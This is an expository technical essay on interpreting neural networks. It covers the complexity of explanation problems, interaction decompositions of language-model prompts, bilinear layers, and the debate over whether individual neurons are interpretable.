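Even if the terms were few enough to read, several results in complexity theory suggest that they would be hard to compute. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, classified common questions about single decisions by computational complexity, assuming that all inputs and the output are yes or no. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, kept this assumption and added questions about all inputs at once. The work on GAMs by Bassan and colleagues adds results for inputs that each take a few possible values.

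| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | GAM classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to flip this decision? | easy | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Which smallest set of inputs guarantees this decision? | NP-complete | easy | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, what share of the possible completions gives a "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
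| Is this input irrelevant to every decision? | easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem is "easy" if some method can solve every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for the other problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are probably harder still.

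The counting question matters most for functional ANOVA because, if the inputs are independent and balanced, the share of completions that give a "yes" equals the conditional average E[f | x_S] from which the terms are built. This average is hard to compute even for a linear classifier, since the threshold that turns its sum into a decision creates interactions that the sum did not have. The averages of the sum itself are easy to compute. Similarly, Bassan and colleagues proved that exact Shapley values are easy to compute for a GAM's numerical output but #P-complete for its decisions. It therefore makes sense to decompose a language model's logits rather than the token it chooses.

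Their results for GAMs assume independent inputs and leave interactions to future work. Adding pairwise terms makes some questions harder to answer. To check whether a set of inputs guarantees a decision, we need to find the lowest score that the other inputs can produce. In a GAM, we can minimise each curve separately. With pairwise terms, the minimisation includes the NP-hard problem max-cut as a special case, so a model can have readable heat maps and still be very hard to check.

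Global questions about networks are sometimes easier than local ones. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets of inputs that guarantee it, but Bassan and colleagues proved that only one minimal set is sufficient for all decisions. That set contains every input that can change a decision. For a language model, this is surely every position, so the answer would be correct but would not help explain the model.

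The results on width bear on the claim that wide, shallow networks are interpretable. Marzouk and colleagues studied networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Exact Shapley values are hard to compute even if such a network has a single hidden layer, but if the width is fixed, they can be computed in polynomial time at any depth. By this measure, wide, shallow networks are harder to explain than deep, narrow ones. Barceló's team found that depth makes some other questions harder, but only with a finer classification than the one in the table. The team does not claim that complexity is the right measure of interpretability, and a person can learn a lot from a linear model's weights without counting anything.

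*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the computation is also intractable for a range of neural networks and tree ensembles when a fixed reference input replaces the averages.

These are all worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) groups the possible subsets of inputs and computes guaranteed limits on the network's output for each group. It splits a group only if the limits are too far apart. A linear model needs no splitting. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 squares, the method found exact Shapley values in 34 seconds. It could do this because the output was constant across many of the 2⁶⁴ subsets of squares.

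On tabular data, the method computed exact values for up to 25 inputs, while the standard approach of trying every subset ran out of memory beyond 20. For one dataset with 60 inputs, it found every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. On three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, however, it could not find tight limits on the values. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

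Estimating values takes much less computation than calculating them exactly. With 10,000 random samples, the error in a conditional average is typically about 1% of the output's standard deviation among those samples, however long the prompt is. If the inputs are independent, estimating one entry of a pairwise table takes four such averages, or about 40,000 runs of the model. This is feasible for a few thousand well-chosen entries if we have a sensible way to fill in the other tokens, but not for all 5 × 10¹⁵.

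## What order of interactions do language models use?

A table that covers every prompt is infeasible, but a much smaller problem is to measure how the output for a single prompt changes when some of its words are missing. Each word is either present or missing, so a prompt of n words has n yes-or-no inputs and 2ⁿ possible versions. The interactions among these inputs show which words the model combines and how many it combines at a time.

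### One prompt with words missing

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the problem with a line from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose that a model scores how positive the line is, and that we replace "never", "fails" or both with a marker for an unknown word. The scores here are invented:

| | "fails" present | "fails" masked |
|---|---|---|
| "never" present | +3 | −1 |
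| "never" masked | −1 | +1 |

If each word is present half of the time, independently of the other, the average score is 0.5. Each word has a main effect of +0.5 when present and −0.5 when masked. The interaction is +1.5 when both words are present or both are masked, and −1.5 otherwise. It accounts for 82% of the variance. A method limited to single words would score "never" and "fails" as mildly positive and miss the double negative.

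These are ordinary functional ANOVA terms. For balanced, independent yes-or-no inputs, functional ANOVA is the same thing as a Fourier transform, which gives each set S of words a single coefficient F(S):

f(masked prompt) = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of masked words in S)

Here F is 0.5 for each word and 1.5 for the pair. The variance of each term is F(S)², so the largest coefficients are the most important.

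A 1,000-word prompt has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, finds the large ones on the assumption that there are few of them and that each involves few words. It works as follows:

1. Pick eight random sets of words and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. Run the model on each.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. The result is 256 sums, and each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients goes into exactly one of them. If only about 100 coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.
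3. Choose a group of words and run the 256 masks again with that group flipped, so that its present words become masked and its masked words present. A sum with one large coefficient F(S) changes sign if S contains an odd number of the flipped words. Repeat this with other groups. Each repetition supplies one more bit of information about S.
4. Work out S from these bits.
5. Subtract the coefficient from the other sums that contain it, and check whether any of them now has only one large coefficient left.

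Flipping one word at a time would identify S but take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX needs only 55 because it uses an error-correcting code. Engineers add check bits to a digital message so the receiver can work out which few bits arrived wrong. SPEX treats the words in S as the wrong bits and the sign changes as the check bits. The code Kang and colleagues chose can locate up to five errors, and a sign misread because of noise also counts as an error.

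The full procedure uses three independent collections of 256 sums, because coefficients that share a sum in one collection often fall in different sums in another. For a prompt of about 1,000 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model. That is a lot for one prompt, but far fewer than the 8 trillion groups of five words to search.

### How much each order explains

Kang's team tested the method on 160 film reviews, using DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify sentiment. They also gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, 100 questions from each of two reading tests. For HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, each input was a whole sentence. For DROP, which requires counting, adding or sorting things mentioned in a paragraph, each input was a word. For both tests, the output measured how likely the model was to repeat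 its original answer.

For shorter prompts, they could also fit the best model of each order directly. The table gives the reconstruction R² on random masks. A dash means the computation was too large.

| Prompts | Main effects | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to order four | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
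| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |

Main effects and pairs are nearly enough to explain a model's output on sentiment tasks. On questions that require the model to combine facts, they leave between a third and a half of the variance unexplained, much more than for any of the tabular networks that Ferrere and colleagues decomposed. In the shortest HotpotQA prompts, triples explain another 14 percentage points of the variance and fourth-order terms another 7. Each input in these prompts is a sentence, so a three-way interaction can involve dozens of words.

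At greater lengths, only SPEX and methods without interactions were practical. On reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, SPEX reached 0.73 with an average of 86 terms, and the best method without interactions reached 0.61. On DROP paragraphs of similar length, the figures were 0.55 and 0.48. So interactions still help, but a large part of the variance remains unexplained, and nobody knows what order of interaction would explain it. Kang and colleagues note that the interactions they found usually involve fewer than five inputs. This is weak evidence that larger ones are rare, because their code cannot find interactions of more than five inputs.

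Some individual results are convincing. In one HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, people had marked three as necessary for the answer, and the strongest third-order interaction was among exactly those three.

### Larger interactions built on smaller ones

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about ten times fewer by exploiting a pattern in the terms that SPEX had found. When they removed one input from one of the largest terms, the remaining inputs also formed one of the largest terms in more than 80% of cases. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large three-way interaction, then "never" and "fails" probably have a large pairwise one.

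This is the staircase structure that makes high-order interactions easy for a network to learn, so it may reflect how these models were trained. But the evidence is limited to 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, and to two models, DistilBERT and the image-and-text model CLIP, neither of which generates text.

ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the model, and fits boosted trees to the outputs. A tree adds one input at a time, so it easily finds interactions that build on simpler terms. An exact formula then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and the method keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on reviews and captioned images. Across four datasets, its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear model, which has no interactions. But the trees did badly when Butler and colleagues tested them on artificial functions built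 from fifth-order interactions with no lower-order terms. The method could therefore fail on a language model that relied on such interactions.

The same approach works for parts of a model. Butler's team switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded its accuracy on questions about American history. The heads contributed almost independently in early layers, but interactions mattered more in later layers, where most of them were between heads in the same layer.

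### Counting from an empty prompt

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied the same question with a different decomposition. It uses the fully masked prompt as a reference and gives each set S of words the effect

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where v(T) is the model's score when only the words in T are visible. The effect counts only when every word in S is present, so the group calls it an AND interaction. An example from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, is "green hand", which means a beginner, although neither word does on its own.

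This choice of reference changes the main effects a good deal. In the film review, the score with both words masked is +1. Adding either "never" or "fails" alone lowers it by 2, so the interaction has to be +6 to reach the actual score of +3. The main effects of the two words are now strongly negative, whereas in the Fourier version they were mildly positive for the same model.

Adding up the effects of all 2ⁿ sets reproduces the output exactly for every masked version of the prompt. Every complete decomposition has this property, though papers in this line of work present it as a guarantee of faithfulness. The important finding is that few of the effects are large. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues from Zhang's group picked ten meaningful words from each prompt and found that 50 to 150 interactions closely reproduced the outputs for all 1,024 masked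 versions, or one interaction for every 7 to 20 outputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports similar sparsity across several models and datasets. This is real compression, but a 1,000-word prompt would require far greater sparsity.

The list is also short partly because it includes OR interactions, which count when at least one of their words is present. Writing an OR of ten words using only AND interactions takes 1,023 terms. The method divides the output between the two kinds of interaction so that few terms remain.

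Zhang's group then compared pairs of open models, with up to about 14 billion parameters, on the same prompts. On average, two models shared between 2 and 22 interactions, while between 58 and 78 occurred in only one of them. The shared interactions were stronger and of lower order. The others largely cancelled each other out, and the group suggests that they behave like noise. That may be right for the full prompt, but removing words deactivates some of these interactions, and the rest may not cancel.

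A network provably has few large interactions if it meets three conditions: interactions above some order have no effect, the average output rises as more words become visible, and it does not rise too steeply. This theorem helps explain sparsity, but it can't show that language models use low orders, because its first condition assumes a limit on the order.

### A different list for every prompt

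All these decompositions are local. Their inputs record whether a word is present, not which word it is, so the interactions found for one review give no direct information about the next.

The list of interactions can change even after a trivial edit to the prompt. Qin and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 50 open models and made small changes to the surrounding template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When an edit changed the model's answer, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. In their case studies, 60% to 80% were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

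High-order interactions were the least stable. Some of this instability must come from the arithmetic, though Qin's team treat it as a fact about the models. An AND interaction of order j is a signed sum of 2ʲ outputs. If each output fluctuates independently by the same small amount, the interaction fluctuates by √(2ʲ) times that amount, which is 2 times for a pair and 32 times for a group of ten. Fourier coefficients avoid this problem because they average over all the outputs, which is partly why Kang and colleagues chose them. Supervised fine-tuning and larger model size made interactions more stable, mainly the low-order ones, which were already the most stable.

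If capitalising one word in a prompt changes the explanation, each explanation could still be correct for its own version of the prompt. But a reader can't use either one to predict what the model will do with a slightly different prompt, which is much of what people want from an explanation.

### The objection to masking

A more serious objection is that people do not write prompts with half of the words missing. A random mask of a 1,000-word prompt nearly always leaves between 450 and 550 words visible, so the tests never come close to the complete prompt. The model's response to such fragments may have little to do with how it processes normal sentences. The response also depends on what replaces the missing words, and no replacement is neutral. Lou and colleagues in Zhang's group use a fixed vector that is supposed to represent no information, but a different replacement would give different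 interactions.

Random masks also hide high-order interactions. Suppose that a model adds 5 to its score only when ten particular words are all present. This happens in one mask out of 1,024, so the rule contributes only 0.024 to the variance of the score. A single word that changes the score by 1 contributes 0.25, about ten times as much. A decomposition could leave out the ten-word rule and still have a high R², even though the rule changes the score on the full prompt by five times as much as the single word does. The low orders that SPEX reports therefore describe how a model responds to fragments, and may understate the order of the interactions it uses on the whole text.

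Kang's team gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the famous puzzle instead of this version. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations without masks, by swapping in synonyms. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

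This is the best evidence that interactions found with masks can matter for ordinary text, but it comes from one prompt and one model. Butler's overview mentions no test on a larger language model, and Zhang's group left out larger and closed frontier models because the many masked runs would take too much computation.

### A family of prompts

Another way to avoid masks is to replace words with other words that fit equally well. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts about the dates of a conference. One prompt says that the conference runs from January 13 to March 13, the same length of time as from May 13 to some later date. The model has to supply the next word, July.

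The prompt has three inputs: the months A, B and C. If we number the months from 0 to 11, the answer is

D = C + B − A (modulo 12)

where "modulo 12" means that counting starts again at 0 after 11. With 12 choices for each month, there are 1,728 prompts. Arora and colleagues ran all of them and repeated the experiment with ten combinations of names, dates and words for "conference". Every combination of months occurs equally often, so the inputs are independent and the averaging formulas of functional ANOVA are exact. Nothing is missing from any prompt.

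The answer to this problem is a pure three-way interaction. Let f be 1 if the answer is July and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1/12. If we know A and B, exactly one of the 12 possible values of C makes the answer July, so the average is still 1/12. The same is true for the other two pairs:

E[f | A, B] = E[f | A, C] = E[f | B, C] = 1/12

Every main effect and pairwise term is therefore zero, and the three-way term f − 1/12 has all the variance. A decomposition truncated to main effects and pairs has an R² of exactly 0. The same argument works for any score that depends only on the answer, so the choice of July doesn't matter.

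A different distribution of prompts would change this. Suppose 90% of conferences last two months, the other intervals are equally common, and C is independent of the interval. The answer is then usually C + 2, and the main effect of C alone has an R² of 0.79. If most prompts people write are like this, a table of main effects could look accurate and still fail on every conference of another length.

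Language models can solve the problem when all intervals are equally common. On prompts with three different months, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first 62% of the time and in its top three 85% of the time. Random guessing among the 12 months would put the right month in the top three 25% of the time.

### From a pair to a triple

Arora's team decomposed the model's internal state rather than its output. At each of the 32 layers, numbered from 0, they recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of every prompt. They split each vector into a mean, three main effects, three pairwise terms and one three-way term. Each term is a vector, and the terms add up exactly to the original.

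They then looked for the interval B − A and the answer. The interval is not stated in the prompt and can appear only in the AB term or a higher-order term, while the answer can appear only in the three-way term. In the middle layers, the AB term depended mostly on the interval, so January–March and June–August had similar vectors. The AB term's share of the total variance peaked at layer 15. It fell around layers 17 and 18, while the three-way term grew sharply and began to depend mostly on the answer.

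A model may not use a pattern that appears in its internal state. The BC and CA terms also depended on the differences between their months, although those differences don't help with this task. Similar patterns appeared when the model only had to name the month after C or pick the second of three dates from a list, so they seem to arise whenever months occur together. The three-way term was close to zero in those simpler tasks.

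Arora and colleagues therefore changed the vector at one layer, let the model continue normally, and measured how often the right month was still among its top three:

| Change at the last token | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the AB term | Accuracy falls most at layers 15–17 |
| Remove the three-way term | Accuracy falls sharply after layer 17 |
| Remove the BC or CA term | Almost no effect at any layer |
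| Keep only the mean and the AB term | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then collapses |
| Keep only the mean and the three-way term | After layer 17, accuracy is higher than in the unchanged model |

Surprisingly, from layer 18 on, the model did better without any of its main effects or pairwise terms at that position. The team suggest that some of these terms interfere with the answer in the final layers.

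Keeping a single term is a weaker test in early layers, because later layers can retrieve the months again from earlier positions in the prompt. The team therefore also tested keeping only the mean, and before layer 17, keeping the three-way term was no better.

When the team removed the AB term at layer 15 and recomputed the decomposition, the three-way term no longer grew at layer 18, so the later term depends on the earlier one. They also replaced the average AB vector for one interval with the average vector for an interval four months longer. At layers 15 to 17, this pushed the model towards an answer four months later. From layer 18, the same replacement had less effect, and they had to change the three-way term instead to shift the answer.

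The AB term also transfers between subjects. Removing the AB term for months made the model less accurate, but the team restored much of that accuracy by adding vectors for intervals between hours, taken from prompts about o'clock times. Three-way terms transferred less reliably until the team rotated them to line up with those of the other subject.

The same sequence occurred in all seven models tested, which came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and had between 3 and 24 billion parameters. It also occurred with weekdays and musical notes, and with hours in the two Llama models. In the Gemma models, the change from the pair to the triple happened over several layers.

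This is the clearest case of a functional ANOVA explaining something inside a language model, but the researchers already knew which three words mattered and what the right answer was. The decomposition is global only within its 1,728 prompts. Adding a fourth month would require 20,736 prompts, and a fifth would require 248,832. Choosing the inputs, or the alternatives for each, would be much harder in a prompt that asks for legal advice.

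The experiment also shows that the order of an interaction depends on what we count as an input. The answer has order three if the inputs are the words in the prompt, and pairs of words are useless. But by layer 15 the model has computed the interval, and the answer depends only on the interval and C. A high-order interaction among tokens can therefore consist of several low-order steps, each using the results of earlier layers as inputs.

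## Can the layers inside a large model be read as wide shallow networks?

A language model computes its output layer by layer, so we can try to explain one layer at a time even if we can't write out the whole model in terms of tokens. The MLP layers are a natural place to start because each is a wide network with one hidden layer, the kind that Sudjianto's team calls intrinsically interpretable.

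### A sum over neurons

Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token position, after the rescaling (normalisation) that comes before each layer. Leaving out biases, a basic MLP layer with m neurons computes

MLP(x) = Σₖ σ(wₖ·x) dₖ, with k running from 1 to m

The number σ(wₖ·x) is the neuron's activation, and dₖ is its output vector, which is the same for every input once training ends. The neuron can only add this vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

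To recover the kind of network that predicted bicycle rentals, choose a direction u, such as the one that raises the logit of "July", and measure how far the layer pushes the vector that way:

u·MLP(x) = Σₖ (u·dₖ) σ(wₖ·x)

This is the earlier formula with output weights βₖ = u·dₖ. It is exact for every input.

Many leading open models use a gated layer instead, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

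GLU(x) = Σₖ (wₖ·x) · σ(vₖ·x) pₖ

Here pₖ is the output vector and σ(vₖ·x) is the gate. In the common SwiGLU version, σ(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. If the first sum is 2 and the gate's sum is 3, the activation is 2 × 2.86 = 5.7. If the first sum is still 2 but the gate's sum is −3, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is −0.3. If the first sum is −2 and the gate's sum is 3, the activation is −5.7, so the neuron subtracts 5.7 times its output vector. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and often interpret them separately.

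When its gate is wide open, a gated neuron is almost exactly a product of two weighted sums, which contains only main effects and pairwise interactions among the coordinates of x. But the gate depends on a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so the neuron can have interactions of any order, as a ReLU neuron can. The layer is therefore a sum of simple neurons, not a sum of effects that each involve only one or two inputs.

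### Layers made only of pairs

If we remove σ from the gate, we get a bilinear layer. Each of its neurons computes

(wₖ·x)(vₖ·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wₖᵢ vₖⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The terms with i = j are squares of single coordinates, and all the others are products of two coordinates, so truncating at order two is exact for any input distribution. With biases, the layer also has linear terms and a constant. A bilinear layer is a pairwise-interaction model by construction, although its inputs are not named columns in a data table.

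Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers to make transformers easier to analyse. A feature here means a direction in the residual stream that stands for something, such as "the current word is a negation". Each input feature contributes separately to the output of a linear layer, while in a standard MLP layer a feature's contribution can depend on all the others at once. The output of a bilinear layer is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, so we can study each pair alone and add up the results. If the input x is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, the output is the sum over pairs of aᵢaⱼ times a fixed vector for that pair, so the analysis works for features as well as for raw coordinates.

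That matters because the raw list of pairs is long. A vector with 512 coordinates has 130,816 pairs, and each direction of the output has its own weight for every pair. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, shorten the list with an eigendecomposition. For a chosen output direction, they collect the weights of all the pairs in a symmetric matrix and find its eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The output in that direction is then

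Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)²

For example, the product x₁x₂ equals

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The interaction has disappeared because each square depends on only one of the two new variables, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. For any single output direction, a bilinear layer is therefore a generalised additive model in rotated coordinates, and every curve is a parabola. But each output direction needs its own rotation, and the new variables may not mean anything to a person.

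### What Pearce's team read from the weights

In small image models, the new variables are often interpretable. Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits and displayed its eigenvectors as images. Of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit, only a few were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected its top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Keeping just a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

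The weights also showed a sign of overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network or training anything, Pearce's team used those pixels to build a pattern that made the network misread digits. Adding noise during training made the eigenvectors look more like digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) had also found that noisy training made the features of bilinear layers easier to interpret.

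Another test came from a public challenge to find the hidden rule a network used to label images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. When Pearce's team trained a bilinear network on the task, it had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the picture. The rule suits the method unusually well, though, because a squared similarity is large both for a picture and for its negative. The method also doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

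Language models are harder to read this way because the inputs and outputs of a middle layer have no labels. Pearce's team described them using sparse autoencoders, which learn candidate features from recorded activations. In a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, they found an output feature that is active at words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its largest interactions pair features for negation with features that predict negative words such as "bad", and neither kind has much effect without the other. This pairwise interaction is readable and resembles the double negative in the film review, though Pearce's team acknowledge that they cherry-picked it.

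In models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most output features with a correlation above 0.75 to the real activation, counting only the cases in which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. The result also depends on the autoencoder. In one experiment, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the usual measures of autoencoder quality hardly changed.

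### What bilinear layers cost

Replacing the usual layers with bilinear ones seems to worsen performance only slightly in small models. On the children's stories, models of about 30 million parameters reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same amount of data. The SwiGLU model matched the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data. After the same training time, the gap narrowed to 1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU, because bilinear layers run slightly faster.

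An existing model can also be converted to use bilinear layers. Pearce's team put a multiplier β inside the gate, which becomes z / (1 + e^(−βz)). At β = 1 this is the ordinary SwiGLU gate, and at β = 0 it is z/2, which makes the layer bilinear. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, gradually lowering β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, and then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long with the ordinary gate, and the gap was still shrinking.

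These results make bilinear layers a serious option, but 1.1 billion parameters is small by current standards. Sharkey noted in 2023 that the evidence that they were competitive came from models of about 120 million parameters, and that larger scales were untested. Anyone trying to explain an existing frontier model also has to work with the layers it has.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

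The sum over neurons is exact in every kind of MLP layer, so the simplest plan would be to label each neuron and read the sum. Early work on image networks did this with some success. Then researchers found neurons, which they called polysemantic, that responded to unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Language models looked harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, describes two results from 2023. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

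The leading explanation was superposition. According to this idea, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap. Suppose that three features share two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only A is present, measuring the vector along A's direction gives 1, and measuring it along B's or C's gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The network can recover any one of the three features perfectly when it occurs alone. If A and B are both present, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. Papers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, showed with toy models that training can produce such arrangements when the useful features are sparse,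 meaning each is absent from most inputs.

Neither neuron in the table stands for a single feature. If real networks work like this, individual neurons mix the concepts we want to read, so we first have to find the hidden directions. Because of this argument, much of the field replaced neurons with learned features, mainly from sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

However, polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network is in superposition, because superposition is only one possible cause. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. For example, a network might have no more features than neurons and give the features perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, even though the features' directions don't overlap.

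### The 2026 case for neurons

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover some of the original polysemantic neurons, argued in an October 2026 essay that researchers had misread the evidence, including their own. The essay returns to InceptionV1, the image network in which they first studied these neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

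Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated concepts to share them, the smaller networks should instead have had neurons with stranger mixtures of concepts. This is the essay's best argument against superposition, but it comes from image models.

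For language models, the essay proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated patterns. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

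The essay presents its account as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure is the weakest part. Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. The idea of offshoots makes the figure even less reliable, because almost any two patterns can seem related after the fact. Watching neurons grow during training is a better test, and Cammarata reports that the pattern held in every case examined. The essay also mentions similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

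*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026) has firmer measurements. Tigges and colleagues tested three things in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first checked how many neurons matter at once. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the highest 3% and lowest 3% of its activations.

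To study what neurons do, they then traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use it, rather than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. They grouped each neuron's activations by these connections and called the groups modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The team agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

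Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and other tests checked the descriptions:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- The judge also predicted strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that was repairable.
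- The agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. The 73% is better evidence, because a vague description could not replace the neuron, though that figure covers only strong activations.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemanticity as widespread in language models, and reports better explanations when each neuron's activations are split into several meanings. This conflicts less with Goodfire's results than it seems to, because a neuron can respond to several kinds of text and still have one effect on the rest of the model.

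### Reading what a neuron adds

Jasmine Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Lisa Dunlap, also of Anthropic, made this distinction central in two posts of November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the word "John". The program is called John the Ripper, and the fourth Gospel is attributed to John. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, didn't mention "John".

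Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read output vectors. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how a small change in a model's internal vector changes something later in the model. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, and uses that map to translate internal vectors into words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

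Shone and Dunlap also answered two other objections. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers, whereas many researchers had believed that the same vector means different things in different layers. The other objection was that a fact is spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

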